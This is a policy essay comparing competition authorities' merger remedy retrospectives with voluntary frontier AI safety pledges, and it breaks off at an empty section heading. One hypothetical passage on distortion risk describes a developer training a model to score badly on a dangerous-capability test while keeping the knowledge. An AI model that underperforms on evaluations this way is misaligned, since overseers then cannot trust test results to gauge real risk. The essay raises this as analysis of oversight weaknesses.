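# What merger remedy retrospectives reveal about enforcing voluntary AI safety commitments

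## Merger remedies and AI safety pledges: what is being compared

When two companies agree to merge, a competition authority can examine whether the combined firm would face too little competition, leaving customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. An authority that expects such harm can block the merger, but more often it allows the merger with a remedy, which is a measure that the firms accept or the authority imposes to prevent harm to competition. Authorities have used remedies for decades, and some have studied years later whether the firms complied and whether complying helped. These studies are called retrospectives.

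Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have made safety pledges about testing, security, disclosure and limits on development. No law required these pledges when the companies made them, and few have a regulator's order behind them. They are also too recent to have much of a record to learn from. Merger remedies have a longer record and raise the similar problem of how to hold a firm to a promise about its future conduct. The lessons from remedies may not apply to AI pledges, because most remedies are legally binding, unlike most pledges.

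### How a merger remedy comes about

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers in two phases, and its guidance *Merger remedies* (2025) covers both. In phase 1, officials ask whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition. If there is, the firms may offer undertakings, formal promises to sell something or to behave in a certain way. They do not have to offer anything, and the CMA cannot order a remedy at this stage. But if they offer nothing, or too little, the CMA sends the deal to phase 2, where an independent panel investigates in depth. If the panel finds it more likely than not that competition would suffer, it can accept undertakings, impose an order or prohibit the merger. If firms fail to carry out their phase 1 undertakings, the CMA can then impose terms by order.

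The European Commission must prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. As Vande Walle explains in *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, the firms can avoid a prohibition by offering commitments that change the deal, which the Commission then attaches to its approval as binding conditions and obligations. In three decades it prohibited 30 mergers and made remedies binding in more than 450. The small number of prohibitions probably understates the effect of the threat of prohibition, which also deters firms from proposing some plainly harmful deals. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission settles by consent order, and the Department of Justice asks a court to enter a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that the court makes binding. If no settlement is good enough, either agency can sue to block the deal.

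A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually through a divestiture (the sale of a business). When Heineken acquired part of the Punch Taverns estate in 2017, it undertook to sell 30 pubs. A behavioural remedy, which US sources also call a conduct or non-structural remedy, leaves the merged firm whole and constrains its conduct. The simplest example is a price cap. According to the CMA, a behavioural remedy aims to make the firm act differently from how its post-merger incentives would lead one to expect. Somebody therefore usually has to monitor whether the firm complies.

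The distinction between the two is not always clear. When Vodafone and Three combined their British mobile businesses, the CMA accepted a legal commitment to an eight-year network investment plan. This was a promise about conduct, but it worked by changing the firm's incentives rather than restraining the firm from acting on them. The CMA reasoned that once the firm had built the extra capacity, it would want to fill it and would compete for customers without further supervision.

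The CMA still considers structural remedies more likely to work than behavioural ones. But the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *A more flexible approach* that the CMA is now more willing to accept behavioural remedies when they last for a limited time and an industry regulator or a monitoring trustee can check compliance. A monitoring trustee is an independent party that checks the conduct of the company bound by the remedy and reports to the authority. The company usually pays the trustee.

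By these definitions, the main AI pledges are behavioural. None of them transfers ownership or takes the decision to release a model away from the company that built it. They should therefore be compared with price caps and supply promises, not with divestitures.

### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists new security testing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone would need to copy it), watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what each system can do and where its use is inappropriate. In the text reproduced by Mondaq (2023), the companies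 also promise to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI to help with cancer prevention and climate change. These promises are less demanding, and a large AI company could hardly fail to keep them.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. This is similar to a sunset clause, which ends an obligation on a set date or when a stated event occurs.

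The British and South Korean governments announced a second, more demanding set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, lists 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

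Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The company would also check how close its models had come to the thresholds. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk under the threshold. On paper, this promise to give up a product is as strict as anything in merger control. But the company itself sets the thresholds (with input from governments and others "as appropriate"), runs the assessment and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. They promised to report publicly how they carry out the commitments, except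 where disclosure would add to the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

In September 2023 some developers began publishing the kind of document that the Seoul signatories later promised. These documents, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks. All three contained conditions for halting development and deployment, and a schedule of tests during training and before and after release. The developers were more tentative about accountability, saying that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. All three frameworks also allowed for revision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers had published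 by December 2025. By then legislators had also begun to use such documents, so the boundary between pledge and legal duty has started to move.

The most recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Six countries signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed that day: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

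Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also joined a general commitment to share information about serious incidents. The wording on outside testing is much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could cite its existing practice as the standard. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

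One clause sounds stricter: the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under their oversight. This is a substantial commitment, but only in countries that have such standards.

A firm that gives undertakings to a competition authority signs a single authoritative text, whereas the published versions of the Paris statement differ in signatories and wording. The list of signatories took a day or more to settle, and the Canadian page described the statement as open to new endorsements and still being updated. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities,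 but the Canadian version does not.

### Three ways for a promise to fail

Implementation means doing what was promised, and effectiveness means achieving the promise's purpose. A promise can be implemented without being effective, as when a developer tests every model before release, as it said it would, but uses tests too weak to reveal the danger.

Failures of the promise itself come in three forms. Evasion is breaking or sidestepping the promise, as when a developer promises outside testing before every release but skips it for one model, or calls the release a "preview" and says the promise does not apply. Erosion is the weakening of a promise through amendment, expiry or changed conditions, as when a developer rewrites its framework so that a capability that used to trigger strict security no longer does. Unenforceability means that nobody can or will penalize a known breach, such as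 a company missing its own deadline for a safety report.

Some real cases will be hard to classify. Suppose a developer relaxes a safeguard a week before a new model would have triggered it. This is erosion if the terms allowed revision and the developer announced the change, even though it resembles evasion. It may also be harder to deal with than an open violation, because the developer has not breached its commitment. The Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to evolve, so they permit such a change as long as the company explains it publicly.

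### The four risks of behavioural remedies

Evasion, erosion and unenforceability describe failures that have already happened. The CMA also has a scheme for assessing the risks of a behavioural remedy before accepting it. The law firm Osborne Clarke summarises these as four risks: specification, circumvention, distortion, and monitoring and enforcement. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI, and the examples that follow are hypothetical.

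Specification risk is the risk that nobody can tell what compliance requires. A merged firm might promise "fair" access to its network without saying at what price. A developer might promise independent testing "where appropriate", then give the testers two days with a model and no access to its internal workings, and nobody could show that the developer had broken its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them.

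Circumvention risk arises because a rule against one kind of harmful conduct leaves others open. A firm under a price cap can reduce quality instead. A developer that has promised to test models before public release can keep that promise while running an untested model inside the company for months. During that time, the model writes code and has access to sensitive systems, creating risks that the promise does not cover.

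Remedies also carry distortion risk, which is the risk of disturbing behaviour that was previously healthy. The CMA warns that remedies which intervene directly in market outcomes may deter new entrants or discourage investment, especially over a long period. If an AI developer's framework requires costly safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to train the model to do badly on that test without removing the knowledge. A costly testing standard that all signatories adopt could also keep smaller developers out of the market.

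Monitoring and enforcement risk remains even when the wording is precise. If a developer promises to guard its model weights against theft by a foreign intelligence service, only its own security staff can see whether it does. Even if one of them reports a lapse outside the company, there may be no body with the authority to order a correction.

How much of this risk is tolerable should depend on the harm. In its response to the CMA's consultation, the consultancy Frontier Economics argued that even remote risks may need to be fully addressed when the damage to competition is clear-cut and severe, but that this standard would be disproportionate in a marginal case. AI pledges do not fit this scale well, because the harms in the Seoul commitments are severe by definition but their likelihood is far from clear.

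### Does the comparison hold?

The most important similarity between merger remedies and AI safety pledges is commercial, because complying with either costs a firm the most when the promise matters. A merged firm under a price cap would earn more without it. A developer that made the Seoul pledge has promised not to deploy a model if it finds a risk it cannot reduce, even after spending heavily on training and while rivals that judge their own risks differently keep selling theirs.

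In both cases, the company also knows more than outsiders do. A competition authority learns about a firm's costs, contracts and plans largely from the firm. Outsiders learn about an unreleased AI model largely from its developer, which chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. In both cases, other people bear the risk that the arrangement fails. The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2019) says that consumers ultimately bear the risk when the authority accepts a remedy that may not fully work. With AI, the people at risk may not be the developer's customers.

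The plainest difference between merger remedies and AI safety pledges is legal force. The European Commission turns a firm's offer into binding conditions, and the CMA can issue an order if a firm breaks its undertakings. An AI company that abandons a pledge faces criticism and perhaps action under general consumer law, but usually no authority has a specific order to enforce against it.

The power to refuse may matter even more, because it shapes the promise before anyone signs. Merging firms want approval, which the authority can withhold, so they improve their offer until the authority is satisfied. The CMA gives considerably less weight to the costs that a remedy imposes on the merging firms than to costs for others, on the grounds that those firms can always drop the deal. The governments that gathered signatures in Washington, Seoul and Paris had no approval to withhold. They could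 press for firmer wording, but a company that disliked it could decline to sign and carry on as before. As one would expect from such a process, the pledges contain more phrases like "as appropriate" than merger remedies do.

Failed remedies are therefore stronger evidence about pledges than successful ones. If firms evade vague promises even when an authority can take them to court, vague promises that no authority can enforce are unlikely to fare better, unless something else holds firms to them. But where a remedy succeeded, the legal order may have been the reason, so its success is much weaker grounds for optimism about a voluntary pledge with similar wording.

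Merger harm is also easier to measure. Economists can compare prices before and after a deal, and the CMA judges a merger against the competition that would have existed without it, although it weighs harms and costs "in the round" without trying to quantify them precisely. By contrast, the gravest harms that AI pledges address are rare or have not happened, so a year without incidents does not show that a safeguard worked. Researchers can often check whether a company has implemented a pledge, such as one to publish a report, even when they can say almost nothing about the pledge's effectiveness.

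The pace of AI development also makes pledges less likely to work. In its 2019 evaluation, the CMA concluded that behavioural remedies might be effective only in very limited circumstances, such as in a technologically mature sector with an established, well-resourced regulator and clear evidence that the need would be temporary. Frontier AI is close to the opposite. The CMA found that behavioural remedies become more likely to be mis-specified over time, even in slower industries. A developer's framework for one generation of models can be out of date within a year, which is a good reason to allow revisions, but developers could also use those revisions to weaken their commitments.

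An AI release can be easier or harder to reverse than a merger, depending on how the model is released. Mergers are hard to undo, and in some of the CMA's earliest case studies the firms had already integrated so far that no effective remedy was left. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it in an afternoon. But if the developer publishes the weights, copies spread and nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards, a problem that the Paris signatories acknowledged. Harm from a stolen model or a biological attack may be permanent, unlike a few years of high prices.

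Some differences could favour the pledges. A firm that breaks a price cap profits from the harm the cap is meant to prevent, whereas a developer whose model contributed to a disaster would probably suffer for it. The developer's interests conflict with its pledge mainly because keeping it can cause delay and cost money. Developers can also update a voluntary pledge when a new danger is discovered, without waiting for a formal review.

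Many safety researchers at AI companies took the job because they share the aim of the pledges, whereas few people join a merged company to restore the competition that the merger removed. These researchers see test results and internal decisions that no outside monitor would find without help, and they can object early. The Paris declaration partly reflects this by including reporting lines that protect internal researchers and a promise by governments to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. The value of these measures depends on what happens to people who use them. Employees rely on the company for their pay and their access, and managers can overrule them.

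Finally, remedies and pledges differ in who makes the promise. Authorities obtain remedies from firms whose deals they expect to do harm. AI companies choose whether to sign pledges, and may sign only what they already intended to do. High compliance among signatories would therefore be weak evidence that a pledge changed anyone's conduct, and the sample might leave out the companies that would have found it most burdensome. Google and Meta signed pledges in 2023 and 2024 but did not sign the Paris declaration, so a count of broken promises under that declaration will not cover either company.

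## What competition authorities found when they reviewed their own cases

Much of the evidence on whether merger remedies work comes from the authorities that negotiated them. American, European, British and Canadian officials have reviewed old cases, mostly by interviewing the firms involved, to find out what happened after the merger. Authorities prefer divestitures, so behavioural remedies, which AI pledges resemble, make up a small part of each review's sample. The authorities came to different conclusions about these remedies.

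### The American studies of 1999 and 2017

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the pioneering review in 1999, covering 35 orders. Its staff relied mainly on interviews with the buyers of divested assets and asked whether each buyer had a viable business in the market concerned. *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), a European Commission staff study that built on the FTC's work, reports that about three-quarters of the divestitures ordered between 1990 and 1994 passed this test.

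Viability is a weak test of a remedy because a buyer can cover its costs and still be too small or too timid to compete effectively with the merged firm, in which case customers have gained little. The test also cannot be applied to behavioural remedies, which have no buyer. The staff did notice that buyers and sellers often pursued interests that differed from the FTC's. A firm forced to sell part of itself would rather sell to a weak rival than to a strong one.

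The second study, *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006-2012* (2017), addressed the harder question of whether the remedies had maintained or restored competition. It covered 89 orders, but the FTC staff examined that question in full for only 50. They wrote case studies of those 50, for which they interviewed buyers and other market participants and required significant competitors to provide seven years of sales data. For another 15 orders, on supermarkets, drug stores, funeral homes, dialysis clinics and other health care facilities, they sent questionnaires to the buyers. For the remaining 24, all in pharmaceuticals, they used the agency's own information and public data.

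Of the 50 case-study orders, 83% were at least a qualified success, meaning that competition recovered even if it took longer than it should have. Every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded. Sales of more limited packages of assets succeeded less often, though most still did. Four orders dealt with vertical mergers, which join firms at different stages of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its supplier. The FTC used only conduct terms in those four orders, and its staff judged them all successes.

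The study's percentages also allow a rough estimate for all the non-structural orders, of which there were ten or so.

| Case-study orders | Number | Failure rate | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 17% | 8.5 |
| Structural | about 40 | 19% | 7.6 |
| Non-structural | about 10 | about 9% | 0.9 |

So roughly one non-structural order failed. The real number could be zero or two, because neither eight nor nine failures out of 50 comes to exactly 17%, and the staff may have calculated their percentages on a slightly different base.

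The numbers are far too small to show that behavioural remedies are more reliable than structural ones, although they failed about half as often. Suppose that conduct remedies for vertical mergers have a true failure rate, *p*. The chance that four in a row succeed is then (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.53. All four succeeded, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 53%. The same calculation for one failure in ten gives an upper limit of about 39%, twice the rate that the FTC found for structural orders. Both limits assume that the cases were typical, which they may well not have been, since the FTC presumably accepted conduct terms where it expected them to work.

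In October 2021, in one of his last acts as an FTC commissioner, Rohit Chopra urged his colleagues to consider rescinding the study, as Perlman reported in *FTC's Chopra Knocks Agency's Merger Remedies Study* (2021). The economist John Kwoka published further criticism of it in 2024.

The study's design leaves room for doubt. FTC staff were evaluating settlements that their own agency had negotiated. Much of their evidence came from buyers the FTC had approved, who may have been reluctant to call their purchases mistakes. The staff could ask whether competition had returned to its earlier level, but they could not observe how it would have developed if the FTC had blocked the merger. Although the study covered 89 orders, the staff tested for restored competition only in the 50 case studies.

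Several points count against the suspicion that staff bias shaped the results. The 2017 test was much stricter than the one in 1999, and competitors' sales figures are a useful check on what buyers say about themselves. A failure rate of about one in six is also awkward for an agency to publish about its own work. The think tank American Action Forum's *Despite Success, Merger Remedies Face Increased Skepticism at Antitrust Agencies* cites the study in objecting to calls for abandoning merger settlements altogether. That argument has some weight for divestitures. Staff bias hardly matters for behavioural remedies, because even a flawless study of ten orders would have left their effectiveness an open question.

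### Access commitments in Europe

The 2005 European study is less encouraging about behavioural remedies, though it covers even fewer of them. Kopke, Kraak and colleagues reviewed 40 merger decisions from 1996 to 2000, containing 96 remedies that they could analyse, out of 227 that the Commission accepted in those years. They chose the decisions to balance remedy types, industries and phases of investigation, and left out abandoned mergers and cases that were still open or before the courts. They also dropped about a quarter of the remedies in the chosen decisions because they could not get enough information about the market.

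The reviewers interviewed 145 people who had been involved in carrying out the remedies, then assessed whether each remedy had achieved its competition objective. To check the interviews, they looked at whether each divested business was still operating three to five years later, and how its market share had changed compared with that of the business the merged firm kept. They also asked buyers whether they would do the deal again.

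These checks suit divestitures but are of little help with access commitments, under which the merged firm lets others use its infrastructure, technology or patents, or frees a partner from an exclusive contract. An access commitment creates no separate business whose survival reviewers can check. The team rated the effectiveness of 85 remedies, only five of which were access commitments. The CMA, comparing this study with its own work in 2019, reported that the access commitments were more likely than other remedies to be ineffective or only partly effective.

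Neither these five cases nor the four American successes can establish a failure rate. The finding still matters for AI, because a developer's promise to let outside evaluators test its models is also a promise of access to something the company controls. But the developer has less to gain from being unhelpful than a merged firm does, because evaluators do not compete with it for customers, as firms seeking access after a merger often do.

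The CMA also pointed out that the European Commission can consider only the remedies the merging firms offer, which may have weakened remedies in Europe. If the Commission rejects an offer, it can only prohibit the deal. Prohibition may be disproportionate, so the Commission may end up accepting remedies that are too narrow.

Canada's Competition Bureau published a study in 2011 that covered both structural and behavioural remedies. The Bureau drew no firm conclusions about the behavioural remedies because the study included too few of them.

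### Twenty-three British cases

The British authorities chose to study a small number of cases in depth. The Competition Commission's *Understanding past merger remedies* (2007) began the programme with four cases, and the CMA, which took over the Commission's work in 2014, had brought the total to 23 by 2023. Officials read the files, talked to colleagues who had worked on each investigation, and then interviewed the merging firms, buyers, competitors, customers and monitoring trustees about what had happened since.

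The CMA chose its cases deliberately. It included remedies that were thought to have succeeded and others that might not have, both simple and complicated remedies, and more behavioural remedies than its normal practice would have produced. The programme is therefore more informative about behavioural remedies than the American or European studies, but its results shouldn't be used to calculate a success rate. The CMA doesn't calculate one, and describes its lessons as qualitative.

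The CMA counted 17 of the 23 cases as involving a full or partial divestiture, though some of these also had a large behavioural element. The other six cases were in aluminium, continence products, gas storage, baby incubators, broadcast transmission and crop chemicals. The CMA concluded from the cases it had reviewed by 2019 that behavioural remedies can work only for a limited period in narrow circumstances. Even then, officials have to design and supervise them with great care, and it helps if an expert third party can do some of the monitoring.

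The continence products case shows that a remedy can achieve its immediate aim and still have a bad side effect. Coloplast bought a competing business in 2002 and, after an earlier plan failed, agreed to a cap on its hospital prices for certain urinary sheaths. The cap was so close to the cost of production that Coloplast asked, without success, for protection in case its prices counted as predatory. In the next round of hospital tenders, it bid exactly at the cap. Its competitors bid higher, close to their previous prices, and Coloplast's share of the hospital market grew significantly. Supplying hospitals helped firms reach the larger market of patients at home, so the remedy probably strengthened the firm it was meant to restrain.

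Coloplast also broke the cap, a binding undertaking that set a specific price. Within a few years, it bid too high in a tender and wrote to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which was responsible for the remedy, to report the breach. According to the CMA's published case studies, Coloplast blamed a new member of staff whose job included complying with the cap but who had not known it existed.

Two remedies in the programme were closer to voluntary measures. In the Draeger and Stericycle mergers, the authority recommended action by government bodies it could not direct. The CMA found neither experience satisfactory and concluded that somebody has to keep pressing for such recommendations to be followed, with advocacy as the only tool. The comparison with AI pledges is imperfect because the government bodies had promised nothing, while a company that signs a pledge has at least said publicly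 what it will do.

### Centrica and the gas store

The best British example of a behavioural remedy that worked, at least early on, concerns Rough, a facility that held 76% of Britain's gas storage capacity and was particularly important to households in winter. Centrica, which supplied gas to homes as British Gas, bought it from the American company Dynegy.

The Competition Commission expected Centrica to discriminate between customers who wanted storage, exploit what it learned from running Rough, withhold information from others and invest less in expanding the facility. It did not expect Centrica to use Rough to drive up the wholesale price of gas. The Commission considered making Centrica sell Rough, but decided that restrictions on conduct could deal with these problems. It kept the sale as a fallback in case Centrica would not accept all the restrictions.

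Under the restrictions, Centrica had to offer storage to everyone on the same terms and auction any space left over before the start of each gas year. It could reserve no more than 20% of capacity for itself in the first year, a limit that fell by one percentage point a year to 15%. It also had to keep the storage business separate from the rest of the group. Centrica, the OFT and the energy regulator Ofgem negotiated the Commission's list of 20 linked restrictions into a 130-page legal document, about half of which was a standard storage contract. Centrica later told the researchers that the threat of a forced sale had led it to offer undertakings it thought might be difficult to make work.

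Supervision was detailed but not very expensive. Centrica sent the OFT and Ofgem reports on the gas going into and out of Rough, on sales of capacity, and on every outage of 15 minutes or more. Ofgem's staff reviewed the reports and met the company every quarter, which took slightly less than one full-time job. Centrica's auditors, KPMG, also checked compliance quarterly, and about 2,500 employees a year had to confirm that they were following the rules. The company put the cost at about £2 million to set up and £250,000 to £350,000 a year to run.

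None of the people the researchers interviewed, including Centrica's customers and competitors, could point to a complaint about compliance, and neither the OFT nor Ofgem had evidence of a breach. This is good evidence that Centrica complied with the terms outsiders could check, such as the limit on its own use of the facility, but weaker evidence that it complied with the rest. For example, Centrica had to tell all its customers about a significant outage at the same moment, but Ofgem could not verify whether it did. Ofgem could only watch Centrica's trading around the time of an outage for signs that its traders had known first.

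The evidence on effectiveness is weaker still. By October 2005 capacity at Rough was 5% higher than at the time of the inquiry, and the researchers took this as a sign that the undertakings had encouraged Centrica to invest. They may be right, because Centrica itself could use only a small share of the storage and so had a reason to create more to sell. But the increase could have had other causes, and the researchers had no similar facility without a remedy to compare with Rough.

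The case study dates from 2007, so it covers only the first few years of the undertakings, which began in December 2003. The CMA's *Rough gas storage undertakings review provisional decision* (2017) records amendments in 2006, 2012 and 2016. After Centrica announced that it would close the worn-out facility, the CMA released it from the undertakings altogether. For most of those years the remedy suited Centrica's situation unusually well, because there was one large physical asset, the gas flows were measurable and the regulator already understood the business.

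### Müller and the milk contract

In 2015 the dairy company Müller bought the fresh milk business of its competitor Dairy Crest. The CMA was concerned about the supply of milk to large supermarket chains in the area served by the Severnside dairy near Stroud, which included parts of Wales, the Midlands and southern and western England. It thought Dairy Crest would probably have shrunk without the merger, but would still have had spare capacity there and a reason to compete for supermarket contracts.

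The remedy was meant to put another company in Dairy Crest's place. Müller had to sell a competitor an option to have up to 100 million litres of milk a year processed at Severnside, so that the competitor could bid against Müller for supermarket business. The option ran for five years, with up to three more to complete contracts already won. The buyer, Medina Dairy, paid a fixed sum up front, which it could recover only by winning contracts, plus a fee per litre based on Severnside's running costs. Müller also had to keep information about Medina's business from the staff who prepared its own bids, and a monitoring trustee checked that it did. The CMA called the arrangement "quasi-structural" because it brought in a new competitor but depended for years on Müller's conduct.

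The CMA reviewed the remedy in 2019, a little over three years after Müller began processing milk for Medina. Medina had never supplied a large supermarket chain before the remedy. It now supplied Iceland and Sainsbury's, and had sold potted cream to Lidl for ten months. The volume of milk Müller processed for it had doubled after the first year. Several supermarkets welcomed the extra competition, and the information barriers inside Müller were working. The CMA judged the remedy "moderately effective" to date, but warned that Medina might be profitable yet structurally weak, with little influence on Müller.

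Medina turned out to be weaker than that. In March 2022 the CMA allowed another dairy company, Freshways, to buy it, because it accepted that Medina would leave the market anyway. The sale fell through, and Medina went into voluntary liquidation that November. In its 2023 review the CMA called the remedy a failure.

Müller appears to have kept its commitments. The trustee who monitored the information barriers told the CMA that Müller took them seriously and had carried out every recommendation. By the criteria the CMA applied in hindsight, the remedy's weakness was its design. It required a company with limited experience of supplying large supermarkets to grow quickly and keep its costs very low, in an industry with thin and volatile margins. The CMA could not establish whether the remedy contributed to Medina's decline. Medina was already insolvent when officials tried to reach it, and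 Müller declined to talk to them.

Another remedy from 2015 was also too recent to judge in 2019. Reckitt Benckiser, which owned the Durex brand, bought the rival lubricant brand K-Y and had to license it in Britain for eight years to Thornton & Ross, which was supposed to use that time to build its own brand. In 2019 Thornton & Ross had not started, and some retailers complained that little in the market had changed. By 2023 it had renamed the product Knect, kept its market position and paid for a national advertising campaign. The CMA considered the remedy successful so far, though the licence still had some months to run. In 2019 the milk contract probably looked more promising than the K-Y licence, because it was already bringing in new business.

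The five new cases in the 2023 review show that a sale does not guarantee success either. In four of them, the merging firm sold a collection of contracts and assets rather than a self-contained business. Where the CMA had left the contents of the sale partly open to negotiation, the merging firm could influence how strong its new competitor would be. Rentokil, for instance, twice sold national customer contracts largely without the local ones that had made it efficient to send staff along the same routes. Both buyers lost money, and neither business had become profitable by the time of the review. In the fifth case, the merging firm sold a complete company, Holchem, which carried on much as before.

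### The limits of asking the firms

Interviews are good for finding out why companies acted as they did. Price data would have shown Coloplast bidding low, but not that a new employee later broke the cap out of ignorance. No public record would show that Centrica offered more because it feared a forced sale. An authority is well placed to collect such evidence because it has the files and knows what each side said during the remedy negotiations.

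Everyone involved in these reviews has an interest in the outcome. A firm under a remedy is talking to the authority that can penalise it for a breach. Officials are assessing decisions that they or their colleagues made, and their organisation has targets to meet. The CMA, for example, must report each year on whether its work is expected to save consumers at least ten times what it costs taxpayers. For its 2023 review, it hired two outside firms, Aldwych Partners and NOCON, partly to make the findings more independent. They were frank about the weaknesses they found, but both work in the system they were reviewing, Aldwych as an adviser to merging companies and NOCON as a monitoring trustee.

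For this reason, an authority's account of its failures is more trustworthy than its account of its successes. The CMA's verdict on Müller is convincing partly because the CMA had no reason to want it. In 2019 the CMA also acknowledged that authorities, including itself, had probably sometimes underestimated the harm to consumers if remedies did not work as planned.

Failures are also harder to study. Medina could not give an interview because it had effectively ceased to exist, and the European team had to leave out remedies it could not get enough information on. This missing evidence may be unevenly split between good and bad outcomes. Interviews also cannot reveal a breach that none of the interviewees knows about, or establish what would have happened without the remedy.

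These problems are worse when a company reports on its own AI safety pledge, since the FTC and the CMA were at least assessing other parties' promises. Outsiders often have no equivalent of the competitors' sales data that the FTC could demand.

Müller also suggests some caution about judging commitments early. The remedy had been running for three years and four months when the CMA called it moderately effective. The White House commitments of July 2023 are now about the same age, and the Seoul commitments are younger. Publishing a safety framework on time is an achievement, as Medina's first supermarket contracts were, but it comes early and is a small sacrifice compared with holding back a finished model.

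Early assessments can still be useful. In 2019 the CMA could not know that Medina would collapse, but it did state what the remedy depended on. A reviewer of an AI pledge can likewise ask which conditions must hold for the company to keep its promise under pressure, and whether anyone outside the company could tell if those conditions stopped holding.

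## What comparisons across many cases show

Economists try to estimate from prices how a market would have developed without a merger, which interviews cannot show. They can often do this without the firms' cooperation, so researchers outside the authorities can do it too, but few have studied remedies this way. Osinski (2020), in *Defining Remedy Success*, found dozens of published retrospectives of mergers but knew of only three retrospectives of merger remedies, all of them divestitures. To compare types of remedy, researchers therefore have to reuse studies of mergers, sort them by what the authority did and average the price changes.

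### How a price retrospective works

Suppose two dairies merge, and over the next two years the price of a carton of milk in their region rises from 100p to 112p. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because feed and fuel also become more expensive. In another region, where neither dairy sells, the price rises from 100p to 107p. Economists use that 7% as an estimate of how much the price would have risen in the first region without the merger, and attribute the remaining 5 percentage points to the merger. They call this method difference-in-differences.

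The estimate depends on how well the comparison region shows what prices would have been without the merger. If a local drought pushed up prices there, the merger will look less harmful than it was. Firms there may also react to the merger, for instance by raising prices because a strong outside competitor has become less aggressive. If 2 of the 7 points came from such a reaction, the merger's true effect was 7 points and the study missed 2 of them.

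Remedies add another difficulty, because the method compares the merger and its remedy with no merger. Suppose the merger would have raised prices by 15%, but the dairies promised to cap certain prices and the rise was only 5%. The remedy prevented two-thirds of the harm, but a study would still find a 5% price rise, which looks like failure. Economists need a merger simulation to find out what the remedy achieved. It uses a model of demand and pricing to calculate prices in situations that never occurred. Osinski describes one by Friberg and Romahn, who compared actual Swedish beer prices after a merger with simulated prices for the same merger without its divestitures. They found that the divestitures had limited the price increases. But simulations rest on strong assumptions that researchers often cannot test.

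Even a reliable estimate may not settle whether a remedy succeeded. In 2013 the casino company Pinnacle agreed with the FTC to sell a St. Louis casino, Lumière, so it could buy its competitor Ameristar. Osinski and Sandford found that Lumière did worse after the sale than a control group, so the divestiture probably did not replace all the lost competition. But gamblers bet more at the two casinos that Pinnacle now owned, total betting in the city rose, and the share of each bet that the merged firm's casinos kept did not rise notably. The remedy therefore succeeded if its aim was to leave customers no worse off, but not if its aim was to restore competition.

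### Kwoka's averages

The best-known comparison is by John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University. For his book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), he collected retrospectives of American mergers and used public records to check whether the authorities had required a remedy. Prices rose by an average of 7.05% after mergers with divestitures and 16.03% after mergers with conduct remedies. The average for all the mergers was 7.2%, according to Kwoka's slides, *Merger Remedies* (2016), so prices rose about as much after mergers with divestitures as they did across the whole sample. Kwoka concluded that neither type of remedy had been especially effective and that conduct remedies were much weaker than divestitures.

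In the slides, Kwoka explains why he would expect this. A divestiture gives control of the business to an independent owner, who makes money by competing. A conduct remedy leaves control with the merged firm and requires it to act against its own interests. The firm will predictably look for ways around the rules, and the authority knows less than the firm about whether it has found any. Kwoka thinks conduct remedies are more likely to work when the product is simple and standardised, the units are kept apart, outsiders monitor compliance and the technology changes slowly.

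### The FTC economists' reply

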